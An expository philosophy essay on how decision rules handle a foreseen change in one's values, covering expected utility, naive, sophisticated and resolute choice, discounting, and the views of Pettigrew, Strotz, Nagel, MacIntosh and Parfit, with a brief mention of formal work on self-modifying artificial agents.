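# Choosing by present values or by the values one will hold and has held: how decision rules treat a foreseen change of values

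## Values, decision rules and the problem of a foreseen change

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it values. Its standard formulas take the values as fixed, but people's values change, and people can often foresee the change. Someone about to become a parent, emigrate or enter a new profession has usually watched others do it and come to care about different things. They have to decide whether to choose by the values they hold now, those they will hold, those they once held, or some combination.

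Economists have written about the problem since Robert Strotz's work of the mid-1950s. Among philosophers, Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives it the fullest treatment, and he starts from his own case. For over a decade he had wondered whether to adopt a child. He knew that as a parent he would have less time for his friends, and he disliked the prospect. But he had also watched friends become parents. They liked their own friends no less than before, yet time with the child had moved from below time with friends to above it. If the same would happen to him, should he judge parenthood by the ranking he had or by the ranking he would get? (His general answer is a weighted average of past, present and future values.)

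### Expected utility

The standard theory needs two kinds of number. A *credence* is a degree of belief, running from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A *utility* measures how much the agent values an outcome, all things considered, where an outcome is an act together with the state of the world in which the agent performs it. The theory combines them in one formula:

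V(a) = Σₛ P(s ‖ a) × U(a & s)

Here a is an act and s runs over the possible states of the world, exactly one of which is actual. P(s ‖ a) is the agent's credence in s on the supposition that it does a, and U(a & s) is the utility of doing a in s. V(a), the *expected utility* of the act, is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is. A rational agent picks an act with the highest expected utility of those available.

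Pettigrew's post on OUPblog illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella on a walk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that carrying the umbrella has utility 3 if it rains and 5 if it stays dry, while walking without it has utility 0 if it rains and 8 if it stays dry. If the walker's credence in rain is 0.3, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.4 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, so the walker leaves it at home.

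Only some features of an agent's utilities are meaningful. If we multiply every utility by the same positive number, or add the same constant to each, the new numbers describe the agent equally well under the theory. Pettigrew compares this to temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit assign different numbers to the same weather, and a city that is twice as hot as another in Celsius is not twice as hot in Fahrenheit. Converting between the scales preserves orderings and ratios of differences. This freedom to rescale causes no trouble within one utility function, but it matters a good deal when someone compares the utilities of two different selves.

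### Changes of belief and changes of value

Suppose the walker now hears a forecast and raises their credence in rain to 0.6. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 3.8 and leaving it 3.2, so the walker's preference reverses, although none of the utilities has changed. This preference change is belief-driven. Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, calls such preferences extrinsic, meaning that a person wants the means because they want the end and believe the means leads to it. Standard theory handles these changes well, since it has a developed account of how credences should respond to evidence, and the expected-utility formula then gives the new preferences. It also covers foreseen changes, since a person who expects to hear a forecast before leaving can plan now for either forecast.

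An *intrinsic value change* is a change in what someone wants for its own sake, which no new belief about means or facts explains. Even if Pettigrew's friends learned that children were better company than they had supposed, they also came to care about something more than they had before. A rough test is to combine the new beliefs with the old utilities. If these produce the new preference, the change was belief-driven. A change can be intrinsic by this test even when news triggers it. For example, a letter announcing a death may leave a sociable person with no taste for company, even though nothing in the letter bears on whether company is worth having.

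Some economists doubt that theorists ever need to assume an intrinsic change in values. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that theorists could explain even addiction and the effects of advertising while holding tastes constant. Pettigrew applies a similar idea to an example in which he prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. If a friend offers on Monday to deliver a tub on Friday, he should obviously ask for chocolate. His values have not changed, because he wants pleasure from food on both days and only the flavour that provides it differs. Pettigrew accepts this account for ice cream but thinks it much less natural for careers or parenthood, where it is hard to name one thing that the person wanted all along.

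Theorists disagree about whether an intrinsic change can itself be rational or irrational. Spohn reports that most think it cannot, and counts himself in the minority. He sets that dispute aside because a foreseen change raises the separate question of how to act now in view of it. Someone who thinks tastes can't be argued about still has to decide whether to take a job that will change their own tastes.

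### What the standard theory leaves open

The formula for V(a) contains a single, undated U. No date is needed if the agent's utilities stay the same from the moment of choice until the consequences arrive. If they will change, there are several candidates for U. Pettigrew pointed out in a 2014 blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, that standard theory offers no guidance on which utilities to use. The post responds to Paul, whose work on life-changing experiences revived interest in the subject.

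Spohn describes the same gap more formally. His *local decision model* consists of one agent at one time, a set of options, one probability function and one utility function. To represent a change of values, the theorist has to build a tree of such models, in which each later point of choice has its own probabilities and utilities. In Spohn's view, even this tree does not contain enough information to determine what the agent should do at the start.

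Can intuition fill the gap? Pettigrew's blog post offers three cases, and they pull in different directions.

- A lover of Disney water parks can pay £100 to join a 20-year waiting list for a new one, but knows that in 20 years such parks will hold no appeal. Pettigrew thinks the person should not pay, which means going by the future utilities.
- A person with liberal views on immigration expects to drift to the right, and can fix now the policy that the country will adopt in 20 years. Pettigrew thinks this person should choose the liberal policy and disregard the later utilities, which the present self rejects as mistaken.
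- A person must decide now whether to accept a dream job abroad that starts in 20 years and would end a friendship. At present the job wins, but by then the friendship will matter more. Pettigrew finds this one murky and thinks both sets of utilities count.

The water park example is weaker evidence for deferring to future values than it seems, because the ice cream analysis fits it. The person may want enjoyment throughout but expect to stop enjoying water slides. If so, their present values, correctly applied, already count against joining the list. That analysis does not fit the friendship and immigration policy examples, because there the person cares now about how things will stand in 20 years, whether or not they bring enjoyment at the time.

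In practice, most theorists use present utilities in the decision rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, the inputs typically match the decision-maker's preferences before any transformation. This is a convention, but an objection that Pettigrew considers, and credits to the philosopher Sarah Moss, might support it. The objection is that a person's present utilities already include everything they care about now, including how much consideration they want to give to their values at other times. If so, there is no further question about which values to use.

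Pettigrew's reply depends on what a utility function is. He grants the objection on the view he calls constructivist, which holds that a utility function merely summarises a person's preferences among acts. But Pettigrew is a realist, who takes credences and utilities to be real states of mind from which preferences derive. A realist can separate a person's *local* utilities, which record what they value at a given time, from the *decision-making* utilities they ought to use when choosing, and can then ask how the second should depend on the first. This makes the question a substantive one but does not settle it, since a realist may still answer that the decision-making utilities should equal the person's present local utilities.

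### The job example

In one of Pettigrew's cases, Aneri has two offers, one to train as a police officer and one to work as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and the conservation job suits her present values. She knows that people's values tend to adapt to their work. Police training would probably make her value conformity more, and police work would then fit her new values very slightly better than conservation fits her present ones.

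A simpler case, with larger gaps between the scores, will be used throughout. A person can take a new job or stay in the present one, and knows that taking the new job would change what they value. Assume everything else is certain, so an option's expected utility is just its utility, and assume for now that all the scores lie on one common scale. Each row below gives a *standpoint*, meaning the beliefs and values the person has, or would have, at one time.

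| Standpoint | Taking the job | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| Past self | 1 | 8 |
| Present self | 4 | 6 |
| Future self who took the job | 9 | not specified |
| Future self who stayed | not specified | 6 |

Staying scores 6 and taking the job scores 4 under *present values*, the utility function the person holds when choosing. Past values favour staying by a wider margin. But if each future self scores the life it actually leads, taking the job scores 9 and staying scores 6.

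This last comparison differs from asking one future self to compare both lives. A person could score the new life at 9 and the old one at 10, and so be content with the job but still wish they had stayed. The example therefore leaves two cells open.

The comparison of 9 with 6 also assumes that the two selves' utilities share a common scale, unlike the comparison of 6 with 4. If we halve every utility of the self who took the job, the ordinary theory says the new numbers describe that self equally well, but the 9 becomes 4.5 and staying scores higher. No such rescaling can reverse the present self's ranking, because both of its scores belong to one utility function. Anyone who wants future values to count must therefore explain how to compare utilities between selves, which is unnecessary if only present values are used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry leaves open whether existing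 attempts to do this succeed, but reports wide agreement that future preferences can matter only if such comparisons make sense.

Pettigrew objects to resolving the conflict as in the ice cream case, by supposing that the person wants one thing throughout, which is to get whatever they value at the time. A chooser with that aim would compare 9 with 6 and take the job. Pettigrew thinks this makes it far too easy to change one's values. Someone with this aim should accept any change, however drastic, that left the new self better satisfied than the old one would have been, and he asks what it would mean to value something while being willing to drop it on those terms. He also objects that this view ties value too closely to the moment. A would-be novelist may care intensely about having written a book only while writing it, and lose interest once it is done. This writer never gets what they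 want at the time they want it, yet starting the book hardly seems irrational.

### Foresight, and whose values count

Whether the chooser predicts the change of values is a separate question from whether the decision rule counts values held at other times when scoring an option, though the two are easily confused.

*Foresight* is predicting how one's values will change and what one will then do. It can alter a decision even when only present values count, because it changes what the person expects to happen. Suppose the person in the job example would most like to take the job for a year, save the pay and come back. Without foresight, the person accepts, expecting to leave after a year. With foresight, the person realises that by then the job will seem worth keeping, so accepting means staying for good. By the person's present values, that is worse than never starting, so the person declines.

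A *non-reflective rule* scores options only by present values, whether or not the chooser predicts that those values will change. In a *reflective rule*, values held at other times count towards the score. Foresight and reflectiveness can come apart in both directions, which gives four combinations:

| | Only present values count (non-reflective) | Values at other times count (reflective) |
|---|---|---|
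| Without foresight | The chooser assumes that today's values will last and scores options by them | The chooser gives past values some weight, but assumes that today's values will last |
| With foresight | The chooser predicts the new values and the conduct they will lead to, and scores both by today's values | The chooser predicts the new values and gives them some weight in the score |

Ulysses, whom Spohn cites as the oldest prototype of the problem, belongs in the bottom left cell. He predicted what he would want when he heard the sirens, gave that desire no weight, and took precautions against it. The top right cell is possible because remembering what one used to value requires no prediction. In the job example, a chooser in that cell would stay, since past and present values agree.

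In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) drew a similar distinction for artificial agents that can rewrite themselves. They classified agents by whether an agent evaluates the future with its current or future utility function, and by whether it assumes that its current or future policy (its rule for picking actions) will select later actions. Their "realistic" agent, which has foresight and a non-reflective rule, combines the current utility function with the future policy.

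Present values may include concern for one's later self, such as a wish that this later self be content. A rule that counts such a wish is still non-reflective, because the later contentment matters only because the present self wants it. A reflective rule counts the later values even if the chooser has no such wish. In the job example, the present self's scores of 4 and 6 include no concern of this kind.

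The word "reflective" is also used for agents that reason about their own decision procedure. The most important property there is *reflective stability*, which an agent has if it would not choose, by its own rule, to change that rule or its values. This is separate from whether a rule is reflective in the table's sense. Everitt and his co-authors proved that their realistic agent, which gives future values no weight, makes only harmless changes to itself. But a reflective rule can lead an agent to give up its values, as it would in the job example if the future selves' scores carried enough weight.

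Choosing by present values alone does not guarantee that those values will stay the same, either. In the model that Everitt and colleagues used, the agent can pair any action in the world with any change to itself, and the change does not affect what it then observes, so it never has to accept new values to get something else it wants. A job, however, can bring a change of values with it. If the new job paid so well that a person scored it at 7 instead of 4 by their present values, and they chose by those values alone, they would take the job and accept the change.

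## Judging by present values alone: naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

The person in the job example chooses only once, but people whose values have changed usually go on making choices, and they make them by their new values. Someone who takes a job can resign later, and someone who tries a drug can stop. A person who judges only by present values has to decide how to allow for these later choices. Theorists of dynamic choice, the study of choices made over time, distinguish three ways of doing so: naive, sophisticated and resolute choice. The differences matter because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, a series of choices can serve a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well.

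### The potential addict

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond described a test case, the "potential addict". *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) likens it to Homer's story of the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths because none who heard it had the will-power to leave. In the version below, with invented numbers, a person can refuse a drug or try it, and after trying it can stop or carry on. Trying it creates a preference for carrying on.

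| Outcome | Present self | Self who has tried the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Never start | 5 | 1 |
| Try it and stop | 7 | 3 |
| Try it and become addicted | 0 | 8 |

None of the three rules compares the two columns, so they need no common scale.

A naive chooser plans as if today's values will last. In the present self's column, trying the drug and then stopping scores highest, at 7, so the person adopts that plan and tries the drug. The person's values then change, so that carrying on scores 8 and stopping scores 3, and the person carries on. By the original values, this is the worst of the three outcomes, at 0.

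A sophisticated chooser uses *backward induction*, starting from the last choice and working backwards. The last choice is between stopping and carrying on, and the person who makes it will have the values in the right-hand column and so will carry on. The sophisticated chooser therefore rules out "try it and stop", compares the remaining options by present values (5 for never starting, 0 for addiction), refuses the drug and ends at 5. In a longer series of choices, the person repeats this step from the last choice to the first. Spohn, in *Strategic Rationality*, gives the everyday example of a former smoker who turns down a cigarette he might well enjoy because he fears becoming addicted again.

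A resolute chooser also picks the plan that scores 7 and tries the drug, but then stops as planned and ends at 7, even though carrying on seems better by then. All three choosers rank the outcomes at the start by the same column and disagree only about which outcomes they can reach.

People can be naive because they don't know their values will change, or because they know and leave it out of their plans. Hammond's naive sailors have never heard of the Sirens, so they think they are choosing between a direct route that gets them home early and a detour that gets them home late. The naive Ulysses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* knows what the song will do to him, but still counts "sail past freely and go home" among his options. It is hard to find anyone who defends naive choice as a rational rule, and theorists mostly use it for contrast.

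### Binding the later self

A sophisticated chooser can sometimes change the later choice in advance by removing an option or attaching a penalty to it. This is called *precommitment*. Suppose the potential addict can arrange for a clinic to cut off the supply after the first try, and the arrangement lowers present utility by 1 unit. Trying with the clinic in place then scores 6. A sophisticated chooser prefers this to never starting, and would do so as long as the arrangement lowered present utility by less than 2 units.

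Ulysses is the standard example. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, he would most like to hear the Sirens without being tied up and then sail home. His second choice is to get home tied to the mast, with some humiliation, and his last is to stay on the island for good. He predicts that if he is free when he hears the song he will stay, so he chooses the mast. Hammond adds that Ulysses can still decide on the ropes after he has steered towards the island, but only before he comes within earshot. After that, he would be giving orders as someone who wanted to stay. Homer's Ulysses plans for this by telling his crew to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go.

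Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, found the same behaviour in ordinary economic life. He took his own academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He thought that people joined Christmas savings clubs with poor returns for a similar reason, and he called joining the army perhaps the supreme precommitment device open to most people. He expected people to regret such steps later, at least for a while, because a precommitment that nobody would ever want to escape has no purpose. He was puzzled that people do not precommit more often. He explained this by their uncertainty about what they will want and what opportunities they will have, which makes them willing to give something up to keep their options open too.

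### Later values as facts to work around

A sophisticated chooser uses the later self's values only to predict what that self will do, and gives them no weight in judging the outcomes. Suppose the self who has tried the drug scores addiction at 800 instead of 8. The sophisticated chooser still predicts that this self will carry on, and so still refuses the drug. If the later self instead preferred stopping, even slightly, the sophisticated chooser would try the drug, because the outcome worth 7 would then be achievable.

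The sophisticated chooser treats a foreseen change of values like any other obstacle to carrying out a plan. Suppose the drug created no craving but left anyone who tried it too weak to get away from the supplier. The sophisticated chooser would reason the same way and reach the same answer. Strotz likewise treated future disobedience as a constraint on which plans a person can carry out, in addition to their budget. The "realistic" self-modifying agent of Everitt and his colleagues treats its future policy in the same way.

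The sophisticated chooser therefore has foresight but is still non-reflective. A reflective rule might recommend addiction if the later self's score were high enough. That may count against reflective rules, or only against giving cravings much weight, but the problem doesn't arise for the sophisticated chooser.

### Reversals that come from discounting

Strotz was mainly concerned with changes of values that result from the passage of time alone. Most people care less about benefits the further off they are. As future dates come closer, the weights a person gives them can change relative to each other.

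Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. They can have 100 on day 10 or 120 on day 12.

| Seen from | 100 on day 10 | 120 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 9.09 | 9.23 |
| Day 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Day 5 | 16.67 | 15 |
| Day 10 | 100 | 40 |

On day 0 this person plans to wait for the 120. By day 1 they are indifferent, and after that they want the 100. They have learned nothing new about either reward, and they apply the same formula every day. Yet the day-0 weights would still favour waiting, so the change is intrinsic by the test in the previous section. Strotz describes someone in this position as "a different person with a new discount function", which is the old function moved forward in time.

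He then asked which ways of discounting avoid such reversals. In his model, a person at date τ gives consumption at a later date t the weight λ(t − τ), which depends only on the delay, and multiplies it by the utility of that consumption. To keep to a plan, the person must go on giving any two dates the same relative weight as both come nearer. Take two consecutive days. As time passes, the delays to them run from, say, 10 and 11 down to 0 and 1, so the ratio λ(n + 1)/λ(n) has to be the same number k for every delay n. With λ(0) = 1, this gives

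λ(n) = kⁿ

which is exponential discounting, a constant rate of discount per day. If k is 0.95, the two rewards are worth 59.87 and 64.84 on day 0, and 100 and 108.30 on day 10. The later reward is ahead by the same 8.3 per cent on both occasions. Strotz proved that no other function of delay guarantees this.

The result applies only to discounting by delay. Strotz pointed out that he might value champagne more on 26 September because it was his birthday, and a weight attached to a calendar date does not change as the date approaches. He also assumed that the utility of consumption on a given date does not change as time passes. Exponential discounting therefore does not protect the potential addict, because the drug changes the utilities themselves.

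Exponential discounting describes people's behaviour poorly. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, reports that experimental evidence favours hyperbolic curves, such as the simple 1/(1 + delay), and that these curves have fitted the behaviour of both people and animals.

### A plan that every self would like to improve

People who discount hyperbolically and cannot precommit can still choose the best plan among those they will carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning. Strotz thought they could find this plan by replacing their own discount function with the exponential one that has the same slope at the present moment. Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that this was a mistake. Shefrin explains that what a sophisticated person should consume now depends on the whole path of later consumption, which cannot be worked out from the slope at one moment.

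Later theorists treated the problem as a game between a person's successive selves. Spohn credits this approach to Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari, who in 1973 proposed looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which each self does the best it can by its own values, given what the other selves do. The game helps with technical difficulties that a rough account of backward induction leaves out. For example, if a later self is indifferent between two options, an earlier self cannot tell from the later self's values alone which option it will take. But each self still evaluates its options by the values it has when it chooses.

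A person can depart from their own best plan even if they choose optimally each year by that year's values. Suppose someone has 110 to spend over three years, gets utility equal to the logarithm of each year's spending, and weights each year by 1/(1 + delay), with the delay in years. In year one, the best plan is to spend 60, then 30, then 20. But in year two the person has 50 left and gives the two remaining years weights of 1 and ½, so they spend 33.3 instead of the planned 30 and leave 16.7 for year three.

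Pollak found that with logarithmic utility, a sophisticated planner consumes exactly what a naive one does. Here both spend 60 in the first year, and they differ only in that the sophisticated planner correctly expects how the rest will be spent.

The first-year self slightly prefers spending 59, 33.3 and 17.7 to what actually happens. So do the second- and third-year selves, who get more in the last year without giving up anything from year two onwards. But they can't have this plan, because if the first-year self saves the extra unit, the second-year self will have 51 and will spend 34 of it. According to Shefrin, it is a general feature of hyperbolic discounting that there are plans a person would prefer to the consistent plan at every point in their life.

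The potential addict is in a similar position. Both selves in the table prefer trying the drug and stopping to never starting, by 7 to 5 and by 3 to 1, but the sophisticated chooser never starts. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, describes refusing the first step in such a case as a kind of precommitment in which the person makes a sacrifice to secure something they could have had without it if they had been able to resist temptation. The main attraction of resolute choice is that it avoids this sacrifice.

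### Why the later self would keep to the plan

Edward McClennen gave resolute choice its fullest defence in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A defender of resolute choice has to explain why the self who has tried the drug, and now scores carrying on at 8 and stopping at 3, would stop.

One answer is that this person cares about keeping to their plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that such a concern belongs in the utilities. If keeping to the plan matters so much that the later self scores stopping at 9, then the later self prefers to stop. A sophisticated chooser would predict this, try the drug and stop, so sophisticated and resolute choice would agree. Resolute choice is a distinct rule only if the later self prefers, all things considered, to carry on but stops anyway. The entry doubts that this makes sense, given what "preference" means. It suggests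 that defenders may be thinking of later "choices" at which the person can no longer choose. In that case resolve would work much like a free precommitment.

A more technical objection is that resolute choice violates *separability*, the requirement that people choose at each point in a decision tree as they would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. Two people might have the same craving and the same options, though one planned to try the drug once and stop, while the other acquired the craving from a hospital prescription and never had a plan. Separability requires them to choose alike, but a resolute chooser stops only in the first situation. Hammond builds the requirement into his account of rational choice, in which what a person does at any point does not depend on earlier plans. Thoma connects it with the philosopher Michael Bratman's worry about "the dead hand of the past",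 that options and preferences a person no longer has seem irrelevant to what they should do now.

Spohn finds McClennen's case for resolute choice convincing, but notes what it presupposes. In a game between independent players, one player can't decide another's move. If one self can settle what a later self will do, they must be stages of one person in some sense that matters for choice. (He thinks sophisticated and resolute choice are each reasonable in some cases, which is one reason he finds the usual decision trees incomplete.)

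McClennen replies that the later self also has something to gain. Piper illustrates this in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* with Irene, who wants to diet but expects to give up. If she can't rely on herself, she will have her dentist wire her jaw shut.

| | Keep to the diet | Wire the jaw | Abandon the diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene when planning | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Irene when tempted | 3 | 1 | 5 |

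When tempted, Irene most prefers to abandon the diet. But an earlier self who expected that would choose to have her jaw wired, because she rates the wire at 4 and an abandoned diet at 1. The realistic alternatives are therefore keeping to the diet and having her jaw wired, and both selves prefer keeping to the diet. In the chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, Piper reads McClennen as wanting a plan that the person can defend both when making it and when carrying it out. Such planning saves resources that the person values at both times.

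The reply applies to the potential addict as described because the self who has tried the drug prefers stopping to never having started. It would not apply if withdrawal were so unpleasant that this self scored stopping at 0 instead of 3, because they would then rather never have started and would have no reason to be glad of the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that Ulysses does not meet the conditions for resolute choice, because his attitudes change. It adds that defenders typically use the rule instead to support people whose preferences among gambles violate an axiom of expected utility theory.

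Even where both selves gain, timing is a problem. When temptation comes, Irene's jaw is not wired and it is too late to have had it wired, so she has a choice between 3 and 5. Piper suggests that gratitude and relief at having escaped the wire could motivate her to keep dieting. Perhaps they could, but then they are part of what she wants at that moment, and the figures 3 and 5 do not include them.

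The philosopher David Gauthier tried to avoid this by assessing ways of deliberating instead of single acts. Thoma explains his proposal with the example of someone who plans to watch one TV episode in a coffee break but wants a second after watching the first. Gauthier would have them ask whether keeping to the resolution leaves them better off than if they had never made it. Without the resolution, they would have foreseen the temptation and watched nothing. They still prefer one episode to none, so they should stop at one.

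Thoma objects that this argument needs a fixed standard. Gauthier developed it for two farmers who can help each other with the harvest. Each farmer's ranking of the outcomes stays the same throughout, so a policy of keeping promises can be judged better for a farmer by that farmer's own ranking. The viewer's ranking, however, changes halfway through. Before and after the break, the viewer thinks a policy of stopping at one episode is best, but during the break the viewer most prefers watching two, which the policy rules out. Thoma allows that the viewer's preferences during temptation might misrepresent deeper desires that have not changed. If so, the viewer has an ordinary reason to resist and mostly does not need Gauthier's argument. This does not apply when the change is intrinsic, as it is for the potential addict.

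### Whether compliance gives past values authority

The resolute chooser makes the plan by present values alone, so the rule is non-reflective at that point. By the time the plan calls for stopping, those values are in the past. Whether the rule is still non-reflective depends on why the later self follows the plan.

If the later self stops because the earlier self valued stopping, past values count towards the choice, and the rule has become a reflective one that looks backwards. McClennen avoids this because, on his account, the later self complies when the arrangement is good by its own values too, so the past values have no authority of their own. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, objects to accounts of this type, among which he includes McClennen's. He thinks they treat a decision as a tool for managing a reluctant later self, which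 makes it more like precommitment than an ordinary decision. People normally act directly on what they decided, without needing an extra incentive.

Ferrero holds that a past decision gives a person a reason to act without deliberating again, but only if they are entitled to believe that they would reach the same conclusion if they did. This works well for someone who decided last week which train to catch, but it does not help the potential addict, who would favour carrying on when deliberating again with new values.

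Sun, in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, defends a stronger view, on which making a resolution creates a new reason to act, much as making a promise does. This can make it rational to stop even after temptation has changed a person's preferences or judgement. The usual objection is that people could then make any act rational by resolving to do it, and Sun replies by comparing resolutions with promises. Even if the reply succeeds, the new reason comes from the act of resolving, so values that a person once held without resolving anything don't create one. In the job example, the past self scored staying at 8 and taking the job at 1 but made no resolution, so Sun's account gives the present self no reason to care about those scores.

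## Whether values held at other times give reasons now

A non-reflective rule gives no weight to the past and future selves' scores in the job example. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that judging by present values alone leaves out reasons a person already has. He was attacking the desire theory of reasons, which philosophers usually trace to David Hume. It holds that people have reason to do whatever would bring about what they want. This dispute is mostly about desires and reasons rather than utilities and decision rules, but it raises the same question of whether the fact that someone will value a thing later, or once valued it, counts in favour of doing anything about it now.

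### Nagel's argument

MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, sets the argument out before rejecting it. It runs roughly as follows.

1. On the desire theory, a person's reasons at any time come from the desires they have at that time.
2. So expecting to have a desire later does not, by itself, give them a reason to do anything about it now.
3. They can therefore have no reason to prepare for something they know they will want to do. They can also have reason to prepare for something they will have reason not to do, or to do something they will have reason to undo.
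4. These results are absurd, because it is irrational to disregard reasons one knows one will have.
5. So the desire theory is false.

Nagel holds instead that reasons are *timeless*, meaning that if there will be a reason to bring something about, there is already a reason to promote it. In the chapter *Nagel's Internalism*, Piper repeats Nagel's example of a future holiday in Italy. The holiday is a reason to speak Italian there, so it is a reason to learn it now, even for someone who has no wish to study now. Nagel thought that people who ignore such reasons treat their future selves as less real than their present ones.

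A desire theorist can answer that most people do care now about how next year will go, and that this present desire gives them a reason to enrol in a class. Nagel wanted prudence to bind people whether or not they have that desire. He also thought that present desires about the future cause trouble of their own. Suppose someone has a short-lived desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow and knows it will soon be gone. Buying the persimmon seems pointless, yet the desire theory appears to recommend it. As *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* explains, the desire theorist can't just dismiss present desires about the future, because the theory needs them to explain prudence. (The paper argues that the theory can account for both.)

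The fourth premise is the most open to doubt, and its plausibility depends on the example. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes a young hiker who jumps between rocks at the edge of a cliff without a rope and does not care that a fall could mean years of pain. It is hard to believe that the hiker has no reason to be careful. But Shemmer also imagines someone who will lose all intellectual interests and devote their life to making money. This person does not think such a life illegitimate, but is not attracted to it now. Premise 4 is much less convincing here, because it would require them to start working now for the success of that later pursuit. Shemmer concludes that future reasons sometimes give people present reasons and sometimes don't, depending on how far they are justified in keeping their attitudes to the future stable.

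### Which changes of value a rational agent could undergo

MacIntosh defends the desire theory by asking how a rational agent's values could come to conflict over time in the first place. A person can ask of any value whether having it helps to bring about the thing valued. Usually it does, because people work for what they want, and then they should keep the value. If replacing it would help more, they should replace it. If it makes no difference, they may do either. MacIntosh then goes through the ways in which a later value can be related to an earlier one:

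- **The values are the same.** Someone who would rather collect peaches than rocks still would.
- **The new value is for a means to what the person already valued.** The collector finds out where the peach market is and wants to go there.
- **The old value already involved the new one.** The collector learns that peaches are a fruit, and so comes to value a kind of fruit.
- **Holding the old value no longer helps.** Peaches become extinct, which leaves the collector free to want to be a philosopher instead.
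- **Having the new value serves the old one.** A prisoner wants only a shorter sentence, but others will help only if the prisoner comes to care about keeping agreements.
- **Something imposes the change.** Growing older will inevitably replace a value with another, and satisfying the new one rules out satisfying the old.

The first four cases raise no difficulty, since the old and new values never require incompatible acts at the same time. The prisoner's values do conflict, because once the prisoner cares about keeping agreements, they will keep one even when breaking it would shorten their sentence. MacIntosh replies that the prisoner was right to act on the old value until it required its own replacement, and is right to act on the new one afterwards. On this view, anyone who insists on acting on both has failed to see that the prisoner had a duty to change.

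MacIntosh also uses cases of this type against Nagel. Suppose a leader who wants to minimise harm can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely wanting to retaliate, although retaliation would do no good. Timeless reasons favour forming the desire, because it makes peace more likely. They also count against the desire, because what it aims at is bad. MacIntosh thinks this leaves Nagel with two conflicting tests of whether to form it. But Nagel could say that forming the desire is rational although the desire itself is not. A referee whom MacIntosh cites makes the similar point that a theory of reasons can be true even if it implies that people should adopt a different one.

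The imposed change is the hardest case for MacIntosh. The old value gives the person no reason to accept the new one, and if they could prevent the change, they should. But they can't, and MacIntosh argues that nobody can be irrational for acquiring a value they were bound to acquire. The person should therefore act on the old value until the change and on the new one afterwards. Before the change, the new value matters only as a fact to plan around, unless the person already wants their later desires met. For example, someone who most wants a demanding career may foresee a desire for children that would probably ruin that career. Like the sophisticated chooser, they should train for a less demanding career, because that is better by their present values than ending up in temporary jobs.

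I don't think this answers Nagel where the change is imposed. On MacIntosh's view, a person can still have reason to advance a project today while knowing that they will have reason to undo it in ten years, which is one of the results Nagel called absurd. MacIntosh replies that the person is never bound by both values at once. Nagel holds that they are, because he thinks a reason they will have is a reason they already have, so the reply works only if Nagel is wrong about that.

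MacIntosh is also unsure how people should act after a change of values has been imposed on them. In a note, MacIntosh raises the possibility that they should keep acting on the old value if they can, because it was the last one they held rationally. If that were right, people would still have reasons to act on some values they no longer hold. In the same note, MacIntosh calls the status of desires that come with growing up "a big issue".

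### The self-interest theory and the present-aim theory

Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that caring about one's whole future is an unstable alternative to acting on present desires, though it is often taken to be the obvious one. He compared two theories of rationality. On the *self-interest theory*, each person has most reason to do what would make their own life go best, with every part of it counting equally. On the *present-aim theory*, they have most reason to do what would best serve their aims at the time of acting.

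Parfit distinguished three versions of the present-aim theory. The instrumental version takes a person's present desires as they are. The deliberative version uses the desires the person would have now if they knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. The critical version, which Parfit favoured, adds that some desires are irrational and give no reasons, and that reason may require other desires. He imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. The man has reason to choose the agony on the instrumental version, but not on the critical version, because his indifference is irrational.

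The critical version can also require people to care equally about all parts of their lives, as long as it doesn't require this to be their strongest concern. This requirement would deal with the case of Shemmer's hiker. If a good life consists in fulfilling one's desires, the requirement would also give later desires some weight whether or not the person cares about them now, which would make the theory a reflective rule.

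The self-interest theory makes equal concern for all parts of one's life, called *temporal neutrality*, the dominant aim. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, defines it as treating the timing of benefits and harms within a life as having no significance in itself. A neutral person may still discount a distant benefit because it is less certain. Neutrality also leaves open what counts as a benefit. If knowledge and friendship are good for people regardless of what they want, someone can be neutral between times without giving any weight to their later values.

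Parfit's objection is that the self-interest theory is neutral about times but not about people.

| Theory | Whose aims or interests count | From which times |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial theories, including Nagel's in 1970 | Everyone's | All times |
| Self-interest theory | The chooser's own | All times |
| Present-aim theory | The chooser's own | The present |

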